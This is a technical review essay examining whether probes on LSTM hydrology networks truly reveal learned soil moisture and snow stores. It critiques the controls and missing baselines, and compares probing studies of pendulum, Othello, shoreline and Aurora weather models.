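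The lasso penalty probably explains part of it. Under the published settings, it sets all 64 weights to zero unless at least one cell has a covariance above 0.15 with snow. Lees and colleagues describe rescaling the targets but not the cells, so a cell whose values have a standard deviation of 0.2 would be dropped even if its correlation with snow were 0.7. The memory could therefore contain information about snow even when all the weights are zero.

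But the small number of snowy catchments doesn't fully explain the failure. If a cell tracked the amount of snow on the same scale everywhere, it would stay near zero in catchments without snow and rise in those with it, so it would correlate strongly with snow across all 669 catchments. The cells used for snow in the Grampians may also change in snow-free catchments, perhaps with the cold. In that case, the formula that estimates snow in Scotland would wrongly indicate snow in Cornwall.

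Within the 33 catchments, the probe's estimates varied little in summer and peaked in winter. Lees and colleagues plotted the two cells with the largest weights against the snow, and one of them, cell 48, was almost flat in summer. This supports the earlier reports of single snow cells. However, an idealised snowpack has a correlation of 0.92 with a plain yearly wave. Such a wave would fit British snow less well, because the snow often melts and returns within one winter, but a median of 0.84 is still less impressive for snow than it would be for a less seasonal variable.

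The snow data are uncertain. When the second referee asked for more detail about their accuracy in Britain, Lees and colleagues acknowledged in the second *Response to Reviewers for Manuscript* that they knew of no direct check of ERA5-Land snow data in northern Scotland.

#### Two products that disagree

The satellite comparison matters because ESA CCI, unlike ERA5-Land, does not calculate soil moisture from the weather. Its grid is coarser, with roughly a sixth as many cells over Britain. Its daily values are also noisy, and Lees and colleagues smoothed them with a seven-day average before fitting the probe. The median correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.85 for the top layer of ERA5-Land.

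Most of that difference may be due to the data. Lees and colleagues compared the two products directly and found a median correlation of 0.50, so no network could closely match both with the same estimate.

The probe's weights on the 64 cells were fitted to the satellite data, while the top layer of ERA5-Land was compared without any fitting. The probe's higher value (0.64 against 0.50) therefore doesn't show that the LSTM follows the satellites better than ERA5-Land does. A fairer test would also fit a regression from all four ERA5-Land layers to the satellite values.

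If the two products are equally good and their errors are independent, a correlation of 0.50 between them implies that each has a correlation of about 0.71 with the actual soil moisture, because 0.71 times 0.71 is 0.50. The probe's estimates, which have a correlation of 0.85 with ERA5-Land, would then be closer to ERA5-Land than ERA5-Land is to the soil. The assumption of equal quality may well be unfair to ERA5-Land, because the satellite estimates are noisy. But the example shows that a correlation of 0.85 or 0.90 with a reanalysis can't be read as the same correlation with water in the ground.

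### States from another catchment or another season

Lees and colleagues ran two controls on soil moisture to rule out the possibility that a probe could produce a good match from almost any set of 64 varying numbers. In one, they paired the cell states of one catchment with the soil moisture of another. In the other, they offset the two series by 180 days, so that a cell state from January was paired with soil moisture from July. They refitted the probes on the altered pairs both times.

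| Soil layer | Correct pairs | States from another catchment | States 180 days away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The correlations for the correct pairs differ from those in the main results, although the paper presents them as the original experiment. The largest difference is in the deepest layer, where the correlation is 0.84 instead of 0.77. Lees and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is nearly half the size of the effect they want to measure in that layer, where using another catchment's states lowers the correlation by 0.16.

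All eight control values are lower than the originals, and Lees and colleagues conclude that the information in the cell state is specific to the catchment and the time. They report similar declines with the satellite data, but no control figures for snow.

The correlations for the wrong catchment are still high. Their squares range from 0.46 to 0.58, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for the correct pairs, so a different catchment's cell state can account for roughly two-thirds of the variance the probe explains. Lees and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of soil moisture across Britain, where many places are often wet in the same month. Some catchments share an ERA5-Land grid cell, so their target values are identical. The remaining third of the explained variance is better evidence of local information, and it is much smaller than the headline correlations suggest.

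Moving the states by half a year has a larger effect. The match declines sharply, so the original match must depend on something besides a shared yearly wave, such as the effects of particular storms and dry spells. If the cells and the soil both followed only a smooth yearly wave, a shift of 180 days would make the two waves almost exactly opposite, with a correlation of about −1. A newly fitted probe could then restore a nearly perfect match by reversing the sign of its weights.

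The decline is larger than expected. British soils are generally wetter in winter than in summer, and a newly fitted probe should still be able to follow that cycle from states half a year away. For the 7–28 cm layer, however, the correlation is only 0.26, which accounts for 7 percent of the variance. The penalties may have kept the probe from using what was left of the seasonal signal, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

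Both controls break the link between the cell states and the weather that produced the soil moisture. They can't show whether the network had to learn anything from discharge to get these results, because a running total of the same weather would also fail with the wrong catchment or the wrong season.

### Changes without levels

The shared probe tracks changes in soil moisture but not each catchment's average level. Lees and colleagues show this at two gauges. On Rea Brook at Hookagate, where average soil moisture is close to the British mean, the estimates lie near the ERA5-Land values. At gauge 15021, the soil is always drier than the British mean, but the estimates vary around zero. The correlation there is still high because correlation ignores offsets. The 60 catchments with the largest offsets were unusually wet or dry, while the 60 with the smallest were mostly in the middle of the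 range.

Lees and colleagues explain that a linear probe with a single constant can't fit a separate average for each catchment, but this is true only if the cells don't supply the averages themselves. Suppose one cell's value equalled 0.005 times the millimetres of water in the soil, in every catchment. A catchment with an average of 100 mm would have an average cell value of 0.5, and one with 200 mm would have an average of 1. A single weight of 200 would recover both averages without separate constants. The shared probe's failure therefore suggests that no cell, and no simple combination of cells, holds the absolute amount of water on a scale common to all catchments.

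The penalties may add to the problem by pulling every estimate towards zero, the British average. For a single cell with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the target, the published settings reduce the best weight from 0.9 to 0.41. The estimate can shrink less when the weight is spread across several similar cells.

There is also a physical reason why the network may not store absolute amounts. If the soil bucket described earlier had another 100 mm at the bottom that never drained or evaporated, the daily flow into the river would be unchanged. Representing those 100 mm therefore wouldn't help a network predict discharge, which depends on how much more rain the soil can take before water runs off. If this explanation is right, missing the average isn't evidence against the idea that the network represents water stores, but it represents something closer to relative wetness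 than to a volume of water.

Lees and colleagues tried several ways to recover the averages. Fitting a separate probe to each catchment worked because each probe then had its own constant. They also kept a single probe and gave it 669 extra inputs, one for each catchment, which are all 0 except for a 1 at the catchment in question. The weight on each extra input acts as that catchment's constant. The typical size of the errors fell markedly, while the correlations hardly changed.

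Neither of these results is evidence about the LSTM. The probe learns the averages from ERA5-Land, through the labels or the separate constants, and would learn them just as well if the cell states contained no information. The label experiment must also have used a weaker penalty than the published one. Each label is 1 for only one catchment in 669, so under the published settings its weight would stay at zero unless that catchment's soil moisture differed from the estimate by about 100 standard deviations.

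The non-linear probe, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, received only the 64 cell values. Its correlations were similar to the linear probe's, but it came much closer to the catchment averages. Lees and colleagues infer that the cell state contains the averages in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

This inference may be right, but the non-linear probe could also have succeeded by identifying catchments. The LSTM's fixed inputs on climate and soil texture probably leave traces in the cell state. A flexible probe could use these traces to tell catchments apart and then learn from ERA5-Land how wet each one is, much as the linear probe did with labels. The non-linear probe has about 1,500 adjustable numbers, compared with 65 in the linear one. If it also predicted average wetness in catchments left out of the fitting, identifying individual catchments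 could not by itself explain the result, although the probe could still have inferred the averages from climate and soil texture.

A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way. Lees and colleagues give the example of a network that uses a cell differently at high and low flow. A flexible, non-linear probe can find such information, but it can also construct the target from related signals, and researchers can no longer read its weights. Lees and colleagues therefore preferred the linear probe for their main results, and said the question of the averages needs further research.

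### From a good match to a physical claim

Lees and colleagues conclude that the LSTM has learned a "physically realistic mapping" from weather to discharge, and that in Britain it gets the right results for physically plausible reasons. They say this may explain why LSTMs perform well on catchments and extreme floods that were absent from their training data.

Lees and colleagues' main argument is that training adjusts the memory only to reduce errors in discharge, so if the memory contains these stores, they must have helped with the prediction. They add that neural networks tend to find simple solutions. With hundreds of catchments to predict, they argue, it is easier to learn the underlying physical relationships than to learn spurious correlations for every catchment.

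The second step is weaker than the first, because the network could have learned something between catchment physics and a spurious correlation. For example, it could have learned a general summary of recent rain and evaporation that is useful everywhere and resembles soil moisture without being a store of water. The first step also needs a test, because a probe shows that soil moisture can be calculated from the cells, but not whether the network's own prediction uses the same combination of cells.

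Both referees reviewed the study by Lees and colleagues favourably. One of them, Gudmundsson, wrote that it was, to his knowledge, the first systematic attempt to interpret the internals of an LSTM for rainfall–runoff modelling. He also valued the satellite comparison and the controls. According to the journal's record, the editor asked for minor revisions in March 2022 and accepted the paper in April. Neither referee asked how well a probe would perform on anything other than a trained network.

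The second referee objected mainly to the draft's tone. The draft had claimed that the LSTM produces more accurate discharge simulations "than any other hydrological model", and had inferred that its intermediate variables might be better too. In response, Lees and colleagues softened the accuracy claim but kept the inference. The inference is still doubtful, because models with different water stores can simulate discharge equally well (equifinality), so accurate discharge is weak evidence that the stores are accurate.

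The study's caveats are more cautious than its conclusion. The researchers relied on existing estimates of soil moisture and snow instead of direct measurements, and they don't necessarily expect anyone to use the probe's output for more than interpreting the network. They report that the findings held when they trained the LSTM from other random starting values, but show results for only one network. Because a probe needs a target, the method can confirm that a known quantity is present but can't discover an unknown one.

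Lees and colleagues also point out that soil moisture and snow are unlikely to explain why LSTMs outperform traditional hydrological models, because most of those models already contain stores for both. The advantage may come from how the LSTM combines the stores with the features of each catchment, or from parts of its memory that match neither store. Those parts could hold traces of human activity such as water withdrawals, transfers between rivers and reservoir operating rules.

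## Unobserved quantities in other networks

Researchers have looked for unobserved quantities in networks that model groundwater-fed rivers, beaches, a pendulum, a board game and the global atmosphere. For the pendulum and the board game, they know the quantity's exact value, whereas nobody knows the exact soil moisture of a catchment.

How a researcher obtains the quantity affects what the result means. Kratzert and colleagues searched a trained network for a single cell that followed snow. Lees and colleagues left their network unchanged and fitted a probe to all of its cells. A researcher can also train the network further with the quantity as a new target, but this can add information the network did not have. Only the first two methods are therefore evidence about what the original training produced.

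### Groundwater in a mountain river

*Decoding LSTM to Reveal Baseflow Contributions in Fractured and Sedimentary Mountain Basins* (2026) describes a search for baseflow in an LSTM with 256 cells. The researchers trained it to predict daily discharge in five small catchments in northern New Mexico, then trained it further on each catchment, with discharge as the only target both times. The inputs did not include baseflow, but they did include two estimates of snow water equivalent, one of them from a water balance calculation.

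The reference values came from HEC-HMS, a US Army Corps of Engineers hydrological model that the researchers set up for the Rio Hondo, one of the five catchments. The model has a shallow groundwater reservoir that drains quickly and a deep one that drains slowly. The researchers calibrated it separately for each year from 2000 to 2004. Several LSTM units had absolute correlations above 0.85 with the modelled baseflow, and the researchers plotted examples for both reservoirs.

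The peaks don't line up exactly. The researchers suggest that HEC-HMS may be wrong, or that the cells may represent something closer to stored water than to flow. The second explanation is doubtful, because in a linear reservoir like the soil bucket described earlier, outflow is a fixed share of storage, so both peak on the same day.

A correlation of 0.85 is also easier to reach for baseflow than for soil moisture. Baseflow is part of the discharge that the network was trained to predict, and in a dry autumn it makes up nearly all of that discharge. The researchers had calibrated HEC-HMS to discharge at the same gauge, so a unit that held a smoothed version of the predicted discharge would match the modelled baseflow fairly well without representing groundwater. They also had 512 values to choose from, because they searched both the cell state and the hidden state.

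The LSTM was also poor at low flows on the Rio Hondo, where baseflow matters most. It overestimated them with a bias of 67 percent, the largest among the five catchments. Such a bias does not affect correlation.

The study's other test is more original because its reference values come from field measurements rather than a rainfall–runoff model. Earlier researchers had measured isotopes and dissolved minerals in the Rio Hondo on 11 dates between March 2012 and March 2013, and used them to estimate how much of the water had spent a short, medium or long time underground. With 11 dates, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Some units passed this threshold for the short and long times, but none did for the medium time.

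This comparison is weak evidence. Even if the network had no connection with groundwater, about 26 of its 512 units would pass the threshold for each class of water on average. The shares of water also change with the snowmelt season, and many of the units probably do too. The researchers treat the comparison as qualitative context and a source of hypotheses. More frequent samples over several years would make it a serious test that few other studies of this kind could match.

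### How a beach responds to past waves

In *Do LSTM memory states reflect the relationships in reduced-complexity sandy shoreline models*, Calcraft, Splinter and colleagues (2024) fitted a regression probe to the cell state of an LSTM that models how a sandy shoreline moves. The probe's target was the equilibrium term of ShoreFor, an established shoreline model that assumes a beach adjusts to past waves. This term is an average of past wave conditions, weighted most heavily toward recent days.

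Such an average has the same form as the water in the soil bucket, which is today's rain plus 0.9 times yesterday's, 0.81 times that of the day before, and so on. Both are sums of past inputs in which older inputs count less, and any network that has a memory and receives the right inputs could hold something similar. A good match alone therefore doesn't show that the network learned the quantity by predicting shorelines.

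Calcraft and colleagues addressed this problem by tracking the probe's skill throughout training. At five of the six transects (the lines across the beach along which surveyors measure the shoreline), the changes in $R^2$ added up to between 0.3 and 0.6. This increase is better evidence that training on the shoreline produced the match than the result from Lees and colleagues, who report only their probe's skill at the end of training. That final skill includes anything a probe could already extract from random weights. The result did not hold at the sixth transect, where the LSTM did not acquire the equilibrium term to a meaningful degree.

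The equilibrium term is calculated, like the stores in a hydrological model. The result shows that the LSTM came to resemble ShoreFor in one respect, and that similarity is evidence about beach physics only to the extent that ShoreFor is right.

### The angle and speed of a pendulum

A rigid pendulum avoids the problem of uncertain reference values because its angle and angular velocity describe its state completely, and both can be measured in every frame of a video. In *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 1,000 one-second videos of such a pendulum and tested it on another 200. They reduced each frame to 28 by 28 pixels and withheld the angles and velocities during training.

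The network compresses two successive frames, $X$, into a short vector $Z_X$. It then does the same with the pair of frames that starts one frame later, $Y$, to obtain $Z_Y$. Training minimises

$$I(X;Z_X) + I(Y;Z_Y) - \beta\, I(Z_X;Z_Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first two terms penalise the network for keeping detail from the frames. The last term rewards it when the earlier vector predicts the later one. Martini and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100, so prediction dominates. The network never has to reproduce the pixels, and it can discard anything in the image that doesn't help predict the motion.

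When the researchers varied the length of the vector, the predictive information rose up to two entries and then levelled off. This matches the two numbers that describe the state of a pendulum. The river studies can't be checked this way because no one knows how many numbers describe the state of a catchment.

To read out the angle, Martini and colleagues froze the network and fitted two types of probe. One computes 512 fixed random functions of the vector and fits a weighted sum of them. The other is a small neural network. They trained the main network ten times from different random starts:

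| Entries in the vector | Probe | Smallest angle error in ten runs | Mean angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Random functions | 1.62° | 15.79° |
| 2 | Small neural network | 0.28° | 13.49° |
| 8 | Random functions | 0.17° | 0.20° |
| 8 | Small neural network | 0.20° | 0.23° |

With two-entry vectors, the best runs are excellent but the average run is much worse. The paper's main results come from the run with the highest predictive information on the test videos. The researchers justify this choice as a way to discard runs where training failed. With eight entries, errors are small in nearly every run. The vectors still vary in only about two independent ways, so the extra entries seem to make training easier without adding to the description of the pendulum.

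The two-entry vectors form a ring. The direction from the centre corresponds to the angle, and the distance from the centre corresponds to the velocity. A weighted sum of the two entries can't give this distance, so a linear probe like that of Lees and colleagues would fail to recover the velocity even though the network encodes it.

The pendulum's state is much easier to observe than soil moisture, which a river network has to infer from months of weather. The angle is visible in every frame, and the velocity can be calculated from the difference between two frames a sixtieth of a second apart. When Martini and colleagues gave the network one frame at a time, the probe still recovered the angle but not the velocity. Recovering the angle took only about 4 to 8 training videos, compared with about 256 for the velocity.

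Martini and colleagues also designed their method to find state variables, by forcing all predictions through a short vector. An ordinary LSTM has no such constraint. Their result is strong evidence that training on prediction can recover a physical state under favourable conditions, but weaker evidence of how often ordinary forecasting networks do so.

### The board in Othello-GPT

The best-known case is a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the type used for language models on sequences of moves. It learned to predict legal next moves without receiving the board or the rules. Because the moves determine the board, the researchers knew the correct state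 of every square after every move.

Non-linear probes recovered the board from the network's internal values with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly. Li and colleagues then adjusted the internal values until the probe indicated a different board, for example one with a single disc turned over, and let the network continue from there. Its predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have memorised them from its training games. These results are evidence that the network's predictions depend on the encoded board, which probe accuracy alone can't show.

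*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later found that linear probes work well after all if they are trained to predict a slightly different quantity. Li and colleagues had labelled each disc as black or white, while Nanda and colleagues labelled it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. They could then change the network's representation of the board just by adding a vector to its internal values.

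The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $p$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when $m \times p = 1$ and white when $m \times p = -1$. If all four combinations of $m$ and $p$ are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with $m$, with $p$, and with any weighted sum of them. The network could therefore encode the owner of every disc perfectly while a linear probe for colour found nothing.

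The same could happen in hydrology. If the LSTM encodes how much more rain the soil can absorb, a linear probe for that quantity might succeed even though the probe for soil moisture missed each catchment's average level. But hydrologists would first have to define and estimate that quantity, whereas anyone can work out the owner of an Othello disc from the rules.

### Soil moisture in a weather model

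Aurora is a 1.3-billion-parameter network that predicts the global atmosphere. It receives temperature, humidity, wind and pressure at the current time and six hours earlier, along with fixed maps of terrain, soil type, and land and sea. It does not receive soil moisture, rain or river runoff. *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such variables can be read from Aurora's internal values.

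They froze Aurora and trained a small neural network, which they call a decoder, for each new variable. Each decoder is a non-linear probe with about 300,000 parameters, compared with 65 in the linear probe of Lees and colleagues. For comparison, they also trained all of Aurora further on the new variables and called the result Aurora+. The table gives the correlation across the pixels of a world map for predictions six hours ahead in 2020.

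| Variable | Decoder on frozen Aurora | Aurora+ |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture, top metre | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| Potential evaporation | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Precipitation | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Runoff | 0.42 | 0.56 |

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that a decoder works best when its variable is closely related to those Aurora was trained on. Potential evaporation, for example, depends mostly on wind, temperature and pressure. The decoder failed for terrestrial water storage, which includes groundwater and has little connection with the current weather. It also failed to predict runoff from snowmelt in the Ob, a river in Siberia.

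Soil moisture seems to be an exception to this pattern. It has the highest correlation of the four, although it depends on processes in the ground that Aurora does not model. How the correlation is measured probably explains much of this. Lees and colleagues calculated correlations over time within each catchment, so only changes counted. A correlation across a map also increases when a decoder reproduces differences that persist from year to year, such as dry soil in the Sahara and wet soil in the Amazon.

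Suppose, for illustration, that average soil moisture varies between places with a standard deviation of 100 mm, and that the soil in each place typically departs from its average by 25 mm. A fixed map of the averages would then have a correlation of $100/\sqrt{100^2 + 25^2} = 0.97$ with the true map on any given day. A decoder could easily learn such a map. Aurora's inputs include soil type, and *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) describes how Aurora's encoder also adds the location and time to its internal values.

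Changes over time are harder for Aurora to capture. It receives only two snapshots of the atmosphere, six hours apart, so unlike an LSTM it can't add up the rain of a whole season. In the combined Ganges and Brahmaputra catchment, the decoder followed the seasonal cycle of soil moisture, but its estimates fluctuated faster than the reference values. One would expect this from a decoder that estimates soil moisture from the place, the time of year and the current weather.

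Other evidence about Aurora has a similar weakness. *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (2025) reports that the internal values distinguish land from sea almost perfectly. But Aurora receives a land-sea map as input, so this shows only that the encoder preserves that information. For extreme heat and an unstable atmosphere, the study found high precision but limited recall in rare events, meaning that most of the events identified from the internal values were real but many others were missed.

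The higher scores of Aurora+ do not show that the original network contained more information than the decoders could extract. Further training changed the network, and Lehmann and colleagues also gave Aurora+ the new variables as inputs. Aurora+ already has the soil moisture from six hours earlier when it predicts the next value. Soil moisture changes so little in six hours that a network could score almost perfectly by copying its input.

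## The case that the match comes from the weather inputs

In any one catchment, the weather is the only input to the LSTM that changes from day to day, so the LSTM's cell state is a function of past weather, whatever the network has learned. Soil moisture is also largely a function of past weather, since rain wets the ground while evaporation and drainage dry it. A sceptic can accept every correlation that Kratzert and colleagues and Lees and colleagues reported and still argue that the cell state and soil moisture were bound to correlate because both depend on the same weather. If so, a probe would do nearly as well on any system that stores a few weeks of weather, including one that was never trained to predict river flow.

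### Two stores fed by the same rain

A pair of leaky buckets shows how strong this effect can be. Both receive the same daily rain $P_t$, but one keeps a fraction $a$ of its water from each day to the next and the other keeps a fraction $b$:

$$S_t = a\,S_{t-1} + P_t \qquad\qquad T_t = b\,T_{t-1} + P_t$$

The first could be the soil and the second a cell in the network's memory. Suppose that each day's rain is independent of every other day's and has variance $v$. Today's rain is then uncorrelated with yesterday's stores, so the variances add. Once the first bucket has run for a long time, $\mathrm{Var}(S) = a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(S) + v$, which gives $\mathrm{Var}(S) = v/(1-a^2)$. In the same way, $\mathrm{Var}(T) = v/(1-b^2)$ and the covariance of the two is $v/(1-ab)$. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation:

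$$r = \frac{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}{1-ab}$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.90$, the correlation is 0.94, although the second bucket loses water twice as fast. With $b = 0.50$, the correlation is still 0.52.

This makes a reported correlation of 0.85 much less impressive. A bucket that keeps 95 percent of its water each day loses half of it in 13.5 days. Any other leaky bucket with a half-life between about 4 and 43 days correlates with it at 0.85 or higher. A memory whose drying rate is three times too high or too low can therefore still match as well as the probe for the top soil layer.

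A probe can do even better because it combines cells. Suppose one cell keeps 90 percent of its content each day and another keeps 98 percent. Individually, they correlate with the 95 percent bucket at 0.94 and 0.90, but their best weighted sum reaches 0.99. With 64 cells covering a range of memory lengths, a probe could approximate almost any leaky bucket even if no cell had the right rate.

Shared seasons raise the correlation further. If a share $q$ of the variance in both series comes from the same yearly wave, and the rest has a correlation of $r_0$, the total correlation is $q + (1-q)\,r_0$. A value of 0.52 then becomes 0.76 when the season supplies half the variance and 0.86 when it supplies 70 percent. (This is generous to very short memories, which follow daily rain more than the season.)

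The argument is weaker for snow. A running total of precipitation does not distinguish snow from rain, and adding a running average of temperature does not help much, because snow accumulates only when precipitation and cold coincide. Tracking snow requires combining the two inputs day by day and holding the result until the thaw. Cell 4 in the Clearwater network did respond to precipitation mainly on cold days.

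### A running record of rain against soil sensors

Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations*, tested how closely a simple record of the weather tracks actual soil moisture. They built a network called LandWM that estimates soil moisture in the US Southern Great Plains from satellite signals and rainfall. They never trained it on soil moisture, and they checked its estimates against sensors 5 cm deep at 28 stations.

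They also built a much simpler model for comparison, which used ridge regression to estimate soil moisture from running averages of past weather. The averages covered rain over time scales from 6 hours to 30 days, and temperature and sunshine over time scales of 1 and 10 days. Each average gave less weight to older values. The researchers also fitted probes to the internal values of LandWM and of a version with no built-in physics.

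| Estimate | Fitted to the sensors | Median correlation, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on LandWM | Yes, one formula for all stations | 0.82 |
| Probe on the version without physics | Yes, one formula for all stations | 0.81 |
| Running averages | Yes, one formula per station | 0.79 |
| Running averages | Yes, one formula for all stations | 0.78 |
| ERA5-Land | No | 0.71 |

Running averages with a single formula for all places are the closest equivalent to the work of Lees and colleagues. They explain at least nine-tenths as much variance as the probes do, although both networks also received satellite observations that the averages lacked. Seasonal variation doesn't account for this, because the running averages with separate formulas and LandWM's own estimate both had a correlation of 0.71 with the sensors after Li and colleagues subtracted a 31-day moving average from every series.

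The running averages did worse in 2025. At the 18 stations with data, their correlation was 0.64 using separate formulas and 0.57 using a single one, compared with 0.71 for LandWM's estimate. A formula that performs almost as well as a network in one year may therefore be less dependable in another.

The result shows that a high correlation with real soil moisture requires very little hydrology, although LandWM is not a river network and the top 5 cm of soil responds quickly to rain.

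### Two calculations from the same weather

ERA5-Land, which supplied the targets for the main results of Lees and colleagues, has the lowest correlation in that table. Its soil moisture comes from a model driven by weather, so the probe's match may show only that two weather-driven calculations agree. If a farmer irrigates a field, neither calculation includes the extra water, so the two can agree while both are wrong.

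Agreement with an imperfect target also says surprisingly little about the soil itself. If the probe has a correlation of $r_1$ with the target and the target has a correlation of $r_2$ with the soil, the probe's correlation with the soil lies somewhere in the range

$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

For $r_1 = 0.85$ and $r_2 = 0.71$, the range runs from 0.23 to 0.97. This is only an illustration, because the value of $r_1$ comes from Britain and that of $r_2$ from the Southern Great Plains. The true figure is unlikely to be near the bottom of the range, since real soil also responds to the weather.

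Soil moisture can be estimated from weather and site data alone, without river data. *High-resolution European daily soil moisture derived with machine learning (2003-2020)* describes an LSTM that does this across Europe, using the previous 365 days of weather and fixed features of each place. Lees and colleagues gave their network the same kind of inputs over the same length of time. The inputs to a discharge network therefore contain enough information for it to resemble ERA5-Land, but why it would keep that information in its memory is an open question.

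The probe also matches the satellite product ESA CCI, though less closely, which answers part of this objection. But some products that use satellites also depend heavily on a model. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) notes that readings from SMAP, a NASA soil moisture satellite, have little or no immediate effect on the mission's Level-4 product when the ground is frozen or covered in snow. In those conditions the product relies more on its land-surface model. The satellite comparison also doesn't answer the two-bucket argument, since a running record of rain would match real soil moisture too.

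Errors in the rain data can help distinguish an estimate of soil moisture from a record of the rain. Li and colleagues found 36 storms of at least 10 mm that a station's gauge recorded but the satellite rain product missed. The sensors measured a median rise in soil moisture of 0.052, about 5 percent of the soil's volume, while the running averages showed none. LandWM, which also received satellite signals from the ground, was closer to the sensor than the running averages were in 26 to 28 of the 36 cases, depending on the training run. Its median rise was only 0.009, so it corrected a small part of the error.

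A standard river-forecasting network can't pass this test, however much hydrology it has learned, because a storm missing from its weather data can't affect its memory. Hydrologists could run a version of the test on networks that also receive recent discharge, which rises after a storm even if the rain data omit it.

### Baselines for a river network

To find out how much of the match comes from training, researchers would have to fit the same probe to quantities computed from the same weather data without any training on discharge. Running sums of past rain and evaporation are the simplest choice. For the British study, one could replace the 64 cells with 64 such sums, covering periods from one day to several months. If the probe also reached 0.85 with these sums, Lees and colleagues' result would be no evidence that the LSTM had learned anything about soil. For snow, a fair equivalent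 would add up precipitation on freezing days and subtract a fixed amount of melt for each degree above zero.

A random recurrent network is a slightly richer baseline, because it can combine inputs in non-linear ways. In the best-known type, the echo state network, the internal weights are random and stay fixed, and the user fits only the output weights, as *Comparison of Deep Neural Networks and Deep Hierarchical Models for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2019) explains. The user also rescales the internal weights so that the effect of the starting values fades over time. Gallicchio, Lukoševičius and Scardapane (2020), in *Frontiers in Reservoir Computing*, write that such networks can represent the recent past richly "even if left untrained". Hydrologists have used them to forecast streamflow on US rivers with accuracy close to that of trained recurrent networks of the time, so a random network's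 memory may hold much of the information needed for a forecast.

The closest comparison would be the same LSTM before training, when its weights are still random. Its score, and so how much it appeared to encode about soil moisture, would depend heavily on the forget gate's initial bias. A cell keeps about half its content each day if the bias starts at zero, and about 95 percent if it starts at 3. By the formula for two buckets, the first cell would have a correlation of 0.52 with a soil store that keeps 95 percent a day, and the second a correlation of almost 1.

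The probe's lasso penalty could also distort the comparison, because cells in an untrained network may vary over a much smaller range than those in a trained one. The probe would then give them little or no weight even if they followed soil moisture closely, and training would seem to have created information that was there from the start. Rescaling every cell to the same variance before fitting would avoid this.

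Lees and colleagues report none of these baselines, and no published study seems to apply them to a network trained on discharge, although such a test could easily be in an appendix. In the nearest example, a shoreline study by Calcraft and colleagues, the probe's skill rose considerably during training at most transects, so it would be wrong to assume that an untrained river network would do as well as a trained one.

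Lees and colleagues argue that stores found in the memory must have helped with the prediction. The missing baselines matter here because, if random weights produce the same signals, finding those signals doesn't show that the network used them.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Language researchers had a related problem with probes. A probe for parts of speech may score well because it has memorised that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the network encodes nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out the two steps. The researcher first gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, then applies these labels throughout the text, so "walk" has the same meaningless label wherever it occurs. The researcher then trains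 a new probe of the same kind on them. The original probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus the new probe's accuracy on this control task.

A probe that scores 95 percent on real labels and 90 percent on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, and memorisation could explain most of its success. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that identified parts of speech with similar accuracy. This supports Lees and colleagues' use of a linear probe for their main results.

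Control tasks can also test whether their non-linear probe could have found the catchment averages by recognising individual catchments. One could give each of the 669 catchments a random number and see whether the same probe can learn to predict it.

Soil moisture is a quantity and not a label, so accuracy has to give way to a measure of error. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) compares the probe's error with its error after random shuffling of the targets:

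$$\mathrm{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real targets}}{\text{error on the shuffled targets}}$$

This probe error reduction is 0 if the probe does no better than on shuffled targets, and 1 if it is perfect. The catchment swap by Lees and colleagues is a stricter control than random shuffling, because neighbouring catchments have similar weather. With $1 - r^2$ as the error, the probe reduces error by roughly half relative to the swap in every soil layer.

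A more recent study of language models has a control that would suit seasonal data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes can identify which internal states from a model's written reasoning help it solve a task. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

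In hydrology, researchers could shuffle soil moisture between years while keeping the catchment and calendar date the same, for example by pairing the cell state for 7 June 2003 with the soil moisture of 7 June 2006. A probe that relied only on the catchment and the season would do equally well on the original and shuffled data. This would be a cleaner control than a shift of 180 days, which changes the season as well as the weather.

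Researchers disagree about how much selectivity proves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74 percent on random labels, about 20 points below its score on real ones. That gap, its selectivity, was the lowest of the probes tested, but the study's other experiments pointed the opposite way. The researchers traced the contradiction to the assumption that a network can't encode random labels. If a network's internal values identify each word, they contain enough information to look up any label attached to that word.

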